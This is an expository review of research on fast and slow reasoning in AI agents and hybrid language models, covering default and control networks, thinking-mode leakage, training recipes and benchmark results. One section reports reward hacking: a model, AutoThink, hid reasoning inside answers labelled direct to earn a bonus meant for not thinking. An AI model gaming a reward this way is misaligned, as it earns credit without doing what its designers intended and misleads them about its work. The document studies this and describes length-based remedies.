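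That penalty explains two further results. The agent responded most slowly when it had to name an ink color that conflicted with the word, as people do. When it could choose between a set of trials in which 90% conflicted and one in which 10% did, it preferred the second. People also avoid the more demanding set.

In a navigation task, the agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal. The goal was in the top left corner 90% of the time and the bottom right corner 10% of the time, and a cue showed which corner it was in. The complete agent reached the goal in either corner. When the researchers removed the control network, leaving the default network to choose actions, the agent went to the top left corner whatever the cue. They compare this to people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who may head for a familiar place instead of the one they set out for.

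A simple default policy can also help an agent learn. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to reach goals on alternate squares of a grid, like the black squares of a checkerboard, and then moved the goals to the other squares. The agent with the complexity penalty found a shortest route to a new goal after fewer attempts than an agent without it.

### What the designers built in

These simulations are good evidence that one formula can lead two networks to take on different jobs. They are much weaker evidence that one objective will split a single system into two, because Moskovitz and colleagues started with two networks, added noise to only one, and had the other determine the final output.

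The formula also has three terms, which train different parts of the agent. The control network learns from the reward and from the penalty for departing from the default. The default network receives no reward and learns to imitate the control network while staying simple. In practice, the two description-length terms have separate weights, although the formula has a single λ. A sum of terms is not necessarily a single objective, as the travel model with its two sets of priorities showed. Here the terms at least share a rationale, since a simple summary of past behaviour can make new rewards easier to find.

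The researchers also varied the weight on the complexity penalty. When the weight was too small, the default network nearly always chose the right action but became very complex. Too large a weight made its choices almost random, and the control network had to override it constantly. The total description length was lowest at a weight of 1. At that weight, the default network's loss equals the total description length, so successful training should produce this minimum, and finding it isn't independent support for the theory.

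A neat division between habit and planning did not arise automatically either. In one task, an agent chooses left or right. Left usually leads to A and right usually leads to B, but each sometimes leads to the other place, and each place has its own chance of a reward. Suppose the agent goes left, reaches B and gets a reward. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will go left again, while one that plans will go right, because that is the more reliable way to reach B.

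Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, report that "certain carefully-chosen" settings made the control network behave like a planner and the default network behave habitually. Over much of the range they tried, the networks showed mixtures of the two patterns, and either pattern could dominate in either network. Moskovitz and colleagues count this in the theory's favour, because people and animals also show mixtures. Allowing for these mixtures makes the theory more flexible, but it also means that the objective alone doesn't predict two distinct styles of thinking.

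Changing one weight can even turn one decision style into two. In another simulation, the agent compared options that differed in several features. With the usual weight of 0.1 on departures from the default, it used the shortcut of judging mainly by a single feature. Cutting the weight to 0.01 made the control network take all the features into account, while the default network kept using the shortcut.

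### Planning that becomes habit

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in which the slow system teaches the fast one. He calls the fast system Mode-1 and the slow system Mode-2, by analogy with Kahneman's System 1 and System 2.

In Mode-2, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts their results with a learned model of the world, and adds up the cost of the predicted states. It revises the actions to reduce the total, carries out the first one or the first few, then plans again from its new situation. In Mode-1, a policy maps the current situation directly to an action, without predicting results or using the cost.

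Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan for just one complex task at a time. LeCun's solution is to turn plans into habits. If planning picks the action ǎ in situation s, and the fast policy would have picked A(s), training reduces

D(ǎ, A(s)),

a measure of the difference between them. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), the slides for an earlier talk, LeCun called this "compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". The fast policy can then act alone or give the planner a good first draft, much as the network and the search help each other in expert iteration.

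In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) describe a design whose overall task is to take actions that minimise expected future cost. The cost is a weighted sum. Some terms are fixed costs that represent drives, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged, and others are learned predictions of future costs. A module called the configurator adjusts the weights to suit the task. A robot might therefore prioritise speed on one errand and battery life on another, but its long-run goal is always to keep the fixed costs low.

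Mode-2 has an internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it searches for actions that score well on this cost, which is represented inside the agent. Mode-1 doesn't search, so it has no internal objective, but it tends to produce the actions that such a search would have chosen. LeCun's position paper reports no experiments, so it leaves open how well Mode-1 would imitate the search.

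### When the fast system drifts from the objective

An imperfect imitation can undermine the claim that the two systems share an objective. Suppose a self-driving car's fast policy steers 30 centimetres to the right of the line that planning would have chosen. On an empty road this hardly matters, but next to a cyclist it could cause a crash. If training measures only the distance between the two actions, it penalises the error equally in both situations, even though the danger is very different. A fast policy could then match the planner closely on average and still do badly on the planner's objective.

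The fast policy can also fall out of date. If the configurator starts to give battery life more weight, the next plan will reflect the change, but a habit formed when speed came first may not. In LeCun's design, the configurator can adjust the fast policy too, but that would help only if the policy had learned how to act under the new priorities.

Moskovitz and colleagues' agent kept up a habit after it stopped earning reward. Pressing a lever earned 1 point half the time, while doing something else always earned 0.1. After a while, pressing the lever stopped earning points, so the agent should have switched. The longer it had trained before this change, the more it still pressed the lever 750 trials later. By then the default network had learned the habit, and the penalty for departing from the default held back the control network. Removing the default network reduced the effect. Moskovitz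 and colleagues answer that relying on past behaviour helps on average, and that there can always be an environment where a particular habit does badly. This is a reasonable defence of habits, but habits can still work against the reward they were learned from.

The navigation task is an even clearer case. Training rewarded the agent for reaching whichever corner the cue indicated. The default network always received the cue but learned to ignore it, and someone who watched that network acting alone would infer that its goal was the top left corner. One training objective had thus produced two networks with different behavioural objectives.

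This was harmless in the complete agent because the control network checked every action. A hybrid language model in non-thinking mode is more like the agent without its control network, because no slower process corrects the answer before the user sees it. The similarity ends there, since the hybrid model's fast and slow modes share the same weights, and nobody adds noise to those weights in non-thinking mode to keep the model simple.

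A shared objective still makes this kind of drift easier to find and correct. Developers can score both modes' answers with the same formula. If the fast mode's answers lose more in quality than they gain from using fewer tokens, developers can try to reduce that loss with further training.

### Effort without systems

The price-per-token example is one of many cost-benefit models of mental effort, in which people think harder when they expect the improvement to be worth the effort. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports two experiments in which people relied more on planning when it was more accurate than habit. The paper describes this as a choice between two systems, but a single system that varied its effort might well produce the same result.

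Some psychologists have therefore argued that the language of two systems only adds confusion to these models. They point to the learned value of control model, which Falk Lieder and colleagues published in 2018. In this model, people learn from experience how much a given amount of effort tends to help in a given kind of situation, and use this to decide how hard to think next time. The model can explain why someone stops trusting a first hunch on trick questions, and the explanation doesn't need the terms System 1 and System 2.

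These critics say that adding the two systems creates two paradoxes. The first is the circularity De Neys describes, in which people must already be deliberating before they can start. The second arises if System 1 decides when to deliberate, because it would have to learn the value of deliberation on occasions when the person was ignoring it.

In Milli and colleagues' analysis, the choice of system needn't involve reasoning, so the first problem doesn't arise. The second isn't a real contradiction, because a system can keep learning while its output is ignored. In Moskovitz and colleagues' agent, for example, the default network continues to learn even though the control network overrides it at every step.

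The critics are right that the cost-benefit calculation doesn't require two systems. Suppose the model in the opening example can also think for 1,000 tokens, and that this gives it a 90% chance of solving the hard problem. The score is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, slightly better than the 0.87 it gets for 4,000 tokens. The same formula applies to all three options and would apply to a hundred more. It favours a small number of options only if choosing among them lowers the score, or if the network or its training makes intermediate amounts of thinking hard to reach.

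## What happens when fast and slow answering are trained into one model?

Developers offer two or a handful of thinking levels, and they disagree about whether one network should provide them all. Since 2025 they have tried most of the possible arrangements. Researchers have also trained smaller models to find out how learning one way of answering affects the other.

### What developers have built

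Alibaba released Qwen3 as a family of hybrid models in April 2025. After the usual training on text prediction, the largest models went through four more stages. In the first, they learned to write long chains of thought by imitating examples. In the second, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved their reasoning. In the third, which Alibaba called "thinking mode fusion", they learned from a mixture of reasoned and direct answers, with a marker to tell the two apart. The fourth applied reinforcement learning to a wide range of everyday tasks.

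By July, Alibaba had switched to separate thinking and non-thinking models, for the reasons Lin later gave. That summer, the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek went the other way and released hybrid models, GLM-4.5 and V3.1. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, looked like a single product to ChatGPT users, but a router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

Hybrids have since become common. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2, Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among the models that have both modes in one set of weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 the same way. Alibaba seems to have returned to the idea, since *SyntaxBench* (2026) gives results for a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking on and off. By September 2026, according to Liu and Honavar, OpenAI and Anthropic were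 offering several levels of reasoning effort. This is closer to the smooth range that Lin wanted, but an effort setting doesn't show whether one network handles every level.

SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, took a different approach with its 519-billion-parameter model, A.X K1. *A.X K1 Technical Report* describes fine-tuning one copy of the network on 4.6 million reasoned answers and another on 2.9 million direct ones. SK Telecom then merged the copies by setting each weight to 0.8 times its value in the first plus 0.2 times its value in the second. In the earlier one-weight example, where fast answers are best at 0 and slow ones at 4, this would give 3.2, which is close to the best value for slow answers but far from the best for fast ones.

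Merging alone can produce a model that writes long thoughts when it should answer directly, or starts a block of thinking and never closes it. SK Telecom therefore trained the merged model on prompts that each came with both a reasoned and a direct answer. It then used reinforcement learning with the same reward for both modes: 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a further −1 for misusing the markers. The reward didn't depend on length, so the model had to learn brevity from the examples it imitated.

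On KMMLU, a test of knowledge in Korean, A.X K1 scored 80.2 with thinking, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 (76.5) and GLM-4.6 (79.9). Without thinking it scored 73.0, behind DeepSeek-V3.1 (78.7) and GLM-4.6 (77.7). An average weighted 80% toward the thinking copy might well produce this pattern, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the scores to show whether it did.

Wang and colleagues tested merging by itself on a much smaller model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base only on reasoned answers and another only on direct answers, then averaged their weights with no further training. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the reasoning model got 22.0% right, the direct model 4.7% and the merged model 9.3%. This result fits the objection that combining separate objectives produces a poor compromise, but averaging two finished networks is much cruder than training one network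 on both kinds of answer.

### Direct answers that aren't direct

The usual failure in a hybrid model trained on both kinds of answer is that it deliberates in non-thinking mode, which researchers call reasoning leakage. The thinking block stays empty, but the visible answer contains false starts, second thoughts and words like "wait".

Leakage must be measured carefully because a good direct answer to a maths problem also includes working. In one example from *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, the prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers measured answer length, counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and used another language model to judge whether each answer contained reasoning. The judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers from three Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, gave the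 judge answers from an older model with no thinking mode. These averaged 703 tokens on the MATH-500 problems, and the judge classed them as containing no reasoning, so it could apparently tell deliberation from ordinary working.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* tests whether thinking data causes the leakage by comparing three models, each trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 examples. The first trained only on reasoned answers, the second only on direct answers, and the third on a mixture of both in a ratio of five to four. Each cell of the table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens.

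| Problems | Training data | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Reasoned only | 86.7%, 4,341 | – |
| | Direct only | – | 53.1%, 430 |
| | Both | 86.1%, 4,539 | 77.4%, 2,971 |
| AIME24 | Reasoned only | 33.3%, 12,325 | – |
| | Direct only | – | 2.3%, 583 |
| | Both | 29.3%, 12,615 | 5.0%, 854 |

Training on both kinds of answer changed the hybrid's direct answers much more than its thinking. When thinking, it scored half a point lower than the thinking specialist on MATH-500 and four points lower on AIME24, where four points is about one problem. Even that gap may not be due to interference, since the hybrid was trained on only about 44,000 reasoned examples and the specialist on 80,000. Learning to reason made the hybrid's direct answers almost seven times as long on MATH-500.

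The non-thinking answers also became more accurate, by 24 points, although Lin expected a badly merged model to be mediocre in both modes. The hybrid used 2,541 more tokens per question, so the specialist is the better choice only if saving a thousand tokens is worth more than about 9.6 percentage points of accuracy. That may well be true for a company that wants short labels on millions of documents, but it probably isn't for a student checking homework. Leakage didn't make the answers less accurate, but it is a failure when the aim is brevity or when users need to know in advance how long an answer will take.

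The leakage was also uneven. On MATH-500, the hybrid's non-thinking answers contained 64,622 reflection words, 61% as many as its thinking answers. On AIME24, they contained only one reflection word, although the problems are harder and might be expected to prompt more deliberation. A uniform effect from the thinking data wouldn't explain this difference.

### Training in two phases

In the same study, training on more data made the direct answers shorter. With 140,000 examples, they fell to 776 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 609 for the original model. Direct answers also got shorter when they made up a larger share of the training data, and when the reasoned and direct answers came from different questions. The benefit of using different questions counts slightly against SK Telecom's paired prompts. But pairing gets two examples out of each question, and the study's own final recipe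 went back to it to get more data.

The order of training also greatly affected the length of non-thinking answers. In two-phase training, which the largest Qwen3 models used, the model learns first from reasoned answers alone and then from a mixture of reasoned and non-thinking answers. Compared with mixing both kinds from the start, two-phase training with 20,000 examples cut non-thinking answers from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH-500 and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME24.

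*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* explains this with an "Interference Hypothesis", under which reasoned answers produce large and frequent gradients that overwhelm the signal from direct answers when the two are mixed. If the model has already learned to reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to do so. The paper offers this as a plausible interpretation and doesn't test it directly. Two-phase training might also work for a simpler reason, such as later examples influencing the model more than earlier ones.

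Wang and colleagues derive a condition that would make a direct test possible. Let g_f and g_s be the gradients of the fast and slow losses on the shared weights, and let p be the share of fast examples. A small training step of size η changes the fast loss by about

−η [p |g_f|² + (1 − p) g_f · g_s].

The first term always improves the fast answers. The second makes them worse if the gradients point in opposing directions, and the fast loss rises overall when

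g_f · g_s < −(p / (1 − p)) |g_f|².

In an even mix of fast and slow training, a single weight might have a fast gradient of 1 and a slow gradient of −0.5. The fast answers then still improve, but half as quickly as they would if the slow gradient were zero. If the slow gradient is −3, they get worse. Opposing gradients therefore make the fast answers worse only when the slow gradient is larger in magnitude than the fast one.

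Long reasoned answers could give thinking much more weight in training than direct answering. If training adds up the loss over tokens, a reasoned answer of 4,341 tokens counts about ten times as much as a direct answer of 430. With five reasoned answers for every four direct ones, thinking would account for about 93% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a heuristic, and averaging the loss within each answer would avoid the problem. Their derivation is purely theoretical. Anyone training a hybrid model could record the gradients from the two kinds of answer and check whether the derivation's condition holds. That would be better evidence for or against interference than the length of the final answers.

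The final recipe in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* combines two phases with 140,000 paired examples. Compared with an earlier recipe that mixed 80,000 examples, it cut non-thinking answers on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and maths, it cut non-thinking answers from 2,014 tokens to 957. But accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, because the reasoning that had leaked into those answers had been helping the model get them right.

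### Separate layers for each mode

If shared weights cause the trouble, giving each mode some weights of its own should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with their Path-Lock Expert design, in which the modes share attention but have separate copies of the feed-forward layers. The extra copy makes the model about 1.67 times as large, but only one copy runs at a time, so answering takes no more computation per token.

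The two copies start out identical and diverge as each trains on its own kind of answer. Engineers blocked gradients between the two halves of a robot controller with a similar aim.

The researchers trained the model on 27,000 examples of each kind. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the researchers kept only those that were correct, reasonably short and free of reflection words. They compared the result with an ordinary hybrid made by the two-phase method. The table shows non-thinking mode only. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

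| Model and test | Ordinary hybrid | Separate feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME24 | 35.3%, 8,665 tokens | 44.7%, 4,101 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 46.0%, 2,514 tokens | 45.9%, 736 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME24 | 3.3%, 1,037 tokens | 26.0%, 1,329 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 30.0%, 2,910 tokens | 30.0%, 3,857 tokens |

The first row is the best evidence that sharing weights can do harm. Separate layers halved the length of the answers and raised accuracy by nine points, so the result can't be explained as a trade between brevity and accuracy. Reflection words fell from 6.01 per answer to 0.35. Accuracy in thinking mode was about the same, at 61.3% compared with 60.0%.

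The results for Qwen2.5-7B are weaker. On GPQA, separate layers made answers a third longer but no more accurate. Reflection words such as "wait" disappeared completely, so their absence does not guarantee short answers. The large gain on AIME24 is also doubtful evidence about the layers. Wang and colleagues describe the training data as identical for both designs, but the ordinary hybrid's MATH-500 result, 63.56% in 593 tokens, exactly matches that of a model in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that was trained on a different dataset. If it is the same model, the two designs differ in both layers and training data.

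The training data matters. When the researchers trained the Qwen3-4B version with separate layers on an easier dataset, its non-thinking accuracy on AIME24 dropped from 44.7% to 14.0%, more than three times the difference that the layers made. In another test, which began from a different version of Qwen3-4B, they had a stronger model rewrite the direct answers to be as concise as possible. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME24 and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH-500. Each mode had its own feed-forward layers in these tests, so the losses didn't come from sharing them. The model probably needed the written steps. This supports Lin's view that the data is the harder part of merging the modes.

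Another test compared the model with separate layers against the two specialists trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. It roughly matched both, scoring 21.3% on AIME24 with thinking and 3.3% without, while the specialists scored 22.0% and 4.7%. So one model with shared attention can do about as well as two models. But the test didn't include an ordinary hybrid trained from the same base, so it doesn't show that the extra layers were necessary.

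Using a completely separate model doesn't guarantee short answers either. The Qwen3-4B model in the table began as the non-thinking model that Alibaba released after its split. Before any further training, that model already averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME24 and got 63.3% right. Its answers were about as accurate as those of the original hybrid Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, and nearly as long. Although Alibaba had removed the thinking mode, the model's ordinary replies to competition problems still contained long reasoning. On MMLU-STEM, its replies averaged just 296 tokens.

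### How rewards bring thinking back

Imitation gives a model short answers to copy, while reinforcement learning only scores what the model produces, and deliberation often scores higher.

One way this happens is through a bonus for answering directly. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem directly and a 90% chance if it thinks. Under Gan and colleagues' reward (2 or −1 for a direct answer, 1 or 0 after thinking), but without their limit on length, the model can expect:

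- 0.5 from a genuinely direct answer
- 0.9 from thinking openly
- 1.7 from thinking inside an answer that counts as direct.

The third option earns the bonus for not thinking while keeping the accuracy that comes from thinking. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. AutoThink had learned to do this, and its supposedly direct answers were almost as long as its reasoned ones.

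One remedy is to limit the length of direct answers. An earlier method, AdaptThink, set one limit for all questions, but Gan and colleagues point out that thinking about an easy question can take fewer tokens than writing out a direct answer to a hard one. If the limit is high enough for hard questions, the model can still hide reasoning in its direct answers to easy ones. Their limit avoids this because it depends on the length of the model's final solutions to the same question. If these average 400 tokens, the limit is 800, and a 5,000-token "direct" answer scores −2 even if it is correct.

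Gan and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On five sets of maths problems, the trained models were more accurate than the models they started from and used about half as many tokens. Hidden reasoning appeared in fewer than 10% of the answers that counted as direct. This is a large improvement for a simple rule, but the rule restricts length rather than deliberation, so a model could still include brief reasoning in a direct answer.

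Thinking can return even without a bonus. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and reflection words rose from 1.3 per answer to 13. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode.

The training method helps to explain the change. As in the bat-and-ball example, the training program weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average, but here it also divides by the standard deviation. With five attempts scored 1 or −1, a single success gets a weight of +1.79 and each failure gets −0.45. If four succeed, each success gets +0.45. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts four times as much as a routine success on an easy one, and Zhu and colleagues found that successes on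 hard questions looked more like thinking. Among attempts at the same question, the correct ones also looked slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones. The difference was small, but training repeats the comparison thousands of times.

The model probably didn't have to learn this deliberation from scratch, because it could already deliberate in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues tripled the change that training had made to the weights, and the resulting model wrote the end-of-thinking marker in 51% of its answers, even though no thinking block was open. The original model never did this in 1,260 non-thinking answers, and nothing in the reward encouraged it. When they amplified the change by various amounts, accuracy rose to at most 72%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode.

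Liu and Honavar estimated how much of the improvement came from this leakage. They compared the model's average internal state in its two modes, measured how far training had shifted the non-thinking state toward the thinking one, and then undid that shift while the model answered. In nine trained models that had improved, this removed between 42% and 79% of the gain. The rest may be new skill or a kind of leakage that the measurement missed. The effect was again lopsided. After reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, the non-thinking state had moved 66% of the original distance between the modes, and the thinking state only 10%.

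*TACLer* (2026) introduces a training method based on a more hopeful view of shared weights. It argues that a model trained only in non-thinking mode may compensate by writing more steps in its answers, while a model trained in both modes can do its hard reasoning in thinking mode and use a compressed version in its short answers. The results of Zhu and colleagues fit the first half of this argument. They seem to conflict with *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, where the model trained only on direct answers wrote the shortest ones, but that model was trained to imitate short answers and was not rewarded for being right. Whether joint training lengthens or shortens direct answers may depend on whether a developer trains the model by imitation or by rewarding correct answers.

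These experiments complicate the advice to give both modes the same objective. When both were rewarded only for correct answers, the fast mode drifted toward the slow one. Adding the same penalty per token to both modes would restrain the drift, but the best response to a question would still be the same whichever marker came before it. A hybrid model with a switch can keep its modes distinct only if training treats them differently, such as by penalizing tokens more in non-thinking mode or providing separate examples to imitate. Different treatment can be reasonable if the switch conveys what the user wants.

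### Letting the model choose

If the best amount of thinking depends only on the question, the model can choose it without the user setting a switch. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Native Hybrid Thinking Models*, train a model to do this. It first learns fast and slow answering from examples, then learns through reinforcement learning which one suits each question. They report that the model adapts to the difficulty and type of question and is more efficient than models that always think.

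*HRBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways to choose between fast and slow answering. A model can choose implicitly as it begins to answer, a router can choose before the model starts, as GPT-5's did, or a system can begin in one mode and switch when something in the partial answer triggers it. The third has the advantage that it can switch when a question that looked easy turns out to be hard. *HRBench*'s scheme also allows a continuous range of token budgets instead of two modes.

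The choice matters because thinking doesn't always help. *SyntaxBench* tested models on operations with individual characters, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when it was given one worked example, and Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. A model that always thought would have used extra tokens on these tasks and scored about the same or worse.

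Leakage goes against the request when a user has asked for a direct answer, but when the user has left the choice to the model, it doesn't much matter whether the reasoning comes before or after a marker, as long as the answer is worth its length. Hidden reasoning earned AutoThink extra reward because the reward depended on the label. A reward that penalized every token, wherever it appeared, would have made hiding pointless. At 0.00002 points per token, AutoThink's "direct" answers would have lost an average of 0.22 points and its reasoned ones 0.24, with no bonus for the label.

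Penalizing a model for the tokens it uses still leaves it to estimate how hard each question is. Alibaba's separate non-thinking model shows how uneven those estimates can be. Its answers varied enormously in length without any explicit modes, but it used only 445 tokens on the average GPQA question and got 42% right. The original hybrid of the same size got 53% by thinking for 7,600 tokens. The two models were trained differently, so length doesn't explain the whole gap, but the non-thinking model may well have stopped too soon on some questions.

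### Whether larger models still interfere

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Leakage declined somewhat with size among the released Qwen3 hybrids. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that on AIME24, non-thinking answers were 40% as long as thinking answers in the 4-billion-parameter model, 36% in the 8-billion and 31% in the 14-billion. Accuracy in non-thinking mode rose from 21% to 29% over the same range.

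Reflection words showed no such trend, and the counts are unreliable. Qwen3-8B produced 184 of them on AIME24 in one evaluation and 24 in another. Even answer length depends on the test conditions. The hybrid Qwen3-4B's non-thinking answers to AIME24 problems averaged 4,636 tokens in one of Wang and colleagues' evaluations and 12,506 in another.

The type of model may matter as much as its size. After training with the two-phase recipe, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, used only three reflection words across all its non-thinking answers to MATH-500. With the same recipe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used 1,535, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used 54. Phi-4 separated the two modes most cleanly but lost accuracy, getting 68% right in non-thinking mode compared with 80% for the standard version without the recipe.

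Under reinforcement learning, the trend with size was the opposite. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, answers became 1.9 times as long in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.1 times in the 4-billion model and 2.7 times in the 8-billion model. In thinking mode, the smallest model got 43% of the problems right and the largest 74%, so the largest had more to gain from using its thinking-mode reasoning in its direct answers.

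Making a model larger should reduce any interference that comes from storing two styles of answer in the same weights. A larger network has more room for both and can more easily learn to keep them apart when a marker indicates which to use. Size probably doesn't reduce the interference that comes from rewarding only correct answers. That reward encourages deliberation in large and small models alike, and if a larger model deliberates better, it gains more reward by deliberating when it is supposed to answer fast.

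## Do behaviour and internals show two kinds of reasoning or a continuum?

Suppose a hybrid model solves 60% of a set of problems in non-thinking mode and 90% in thinking mode. It may have two kinds of reasoning, or it may do more of one kind in thinking mode. These explanations lead to different predictions about its mistakes and about the effects of altering its network.

If there are two kinds of reasoning, each should have its own typical errors, and some parts of the network should matter to one but not the other. The best evidence would be what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one part makes the slow answers worse but not the fast ones, and damage to another part does the opposite.

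If there is a continuum, errors should become rarer as computation increases but not change much in kind. Intermediate settings should give intermediate results, and damage to any important part should harm both modes.

A model could also have one set of reasoning skills and a switch that controls how much it uses them. Its behaviour might then change abruptly between modes even though both use the same mechanisms. The switch can be a short piece of text. In Qwen3, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software starts the model's reply with an empty thinking block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. The weights are the same in both modes, so a second mechanism would have to be a part of the network that this text activates.

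Wang and colleagues found that non-thinking answers often contain deliberation, which weakens comparisons between the thinking and non-thinking modes. If the errors look alike in both modes, the model may have been deliberating in both.

### Problems that tempt people

Giving the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem is the classic sign of fast thinking in people. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, looked for the same sign in OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They used 150 new problems modelled on the three in Frederick's test, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. They also gave the problems to 500 people.

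| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting ones, some nonsensical. The tempting wrong answers became common as models grew, then almost disappeared with ChatGPT. These models are now outdated, but the experiment is still a useful test of the idea that fast processing has characteristic errors.

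ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, which might explain its success. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. GPT-4 still got 88% right and gave the tempting wrong answer only 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly. So a model can answer at once without making the typical intuitive error, much as many people who solve such puzzles get them right from the start.

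The older GPT-3 could learn to do this too. When the researchers put 30 solved bat-and-ball problems in the prompt, its accuracy on that type rose from 0% to about 78%. The problems are so alike that they can all be solved with the shortcut of subtracting the stated price difference from the total and halving the result. For the camera, this gives (1.40 − 1.00) / 2 = 0.20. GPT-4 may have used a shortcut like this or a compressed version of the algebra, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

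Written reasoning changed the kind of error GPT-3 made. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, and other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. We would expect this shift if GPT-3 had two kinds of reasoning, but also if it applied one kind for longer, because a long calculation avoids the tempting answer but has more steps that can go wrong.

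### A spectrum of styles

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models toward intuitive or deliberate answers, then tested points in between. They built 2,000 questions around ten heuristics, or mental shortcuts, including overconfidence and anchoring on the first number seen. Each question had an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. For a question about an upcoming job interview, for example, the intuitive answer was that success is certain, while the deliberate one stressed preparation. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and an expert revised about a fifth of them.

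The deliberate answers were originally much longer. Ziabari and colleagues evened out the lengths to averages of 82 and 84 tokens so that models wouldn't learn to prefer one style for its length. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to make one style of answer more probable and the other less probable. The table gives Llama's accuracy with one of the two training methods they tried.

| Test | Fast style | Original model | Slow style |
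|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| Joining last letters (symbolic) | 83.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

The slow style helped with arithmetic. The fast style's advantage on commonsense questions is less impressive, because it improved on the original model by at most 1.4 points. Most of the gap between the two styles on StrategyQA comes from slow training making the model worse, and with the other training method, slow training lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

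Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven Llama models on mixtures of fast and slow answers, with the share of slow answers ranging from 12.5% to 87.5%. As that share rose, accuracy steadily increased on arithmetic and symbolic tests and decreased on commonsense ones. The fit was close on every test (r² above 0.9), with no sudden jumps. They concluded that the shift from fast to slow reasoning is gradual.

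However, two separate modes would produce the same smooth averages. If a model gives a slow answer with probability m and a fast one otherwise, its average accuracy is

(1 − m) × accuracy when fast + m × accuracy when slow.

On SingleEq, a model that answered half the questions in each style would score 85.8%, midway between 77.2% and 94.4%, without giving any answer in an intermediate style. The formula describes a straight line, so a close fit to a line is not evidence against a mixture. A mixture is quite plausible because every training example was in one style or the other.

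To tell switching from blending, researchers would need to look at individual answers, because the average could be the same in both cases. Ziabari and colleagues found that the slow-style model used more hedging words, such as "might" and "possibly". Suppose its answers to some question contain about ten of these and the fast-style model's contain about two. If the half-and-half model switches between two modes, its repeated answers to that question should form two clusters, near two and near ten, with an average of six. If it has a blended style, most answers should contain about six.

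Scoring answers as right or wrong wouldn't reveal the clusters, since every answer scores 1 or 0. But accuracy on single questions could still rule out a simple mixture of two modes, because a mixture can't solve a question more often than the better mode does. A half-and-half model that did so would have to be using some other process.

Finding two clusters wouldn't prove that there are two mechanisms, because one mechanism could produce both styles depending on how the answer starts. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so an early "wait" can lead to a long deliberation and an early "yes" to a short reply.

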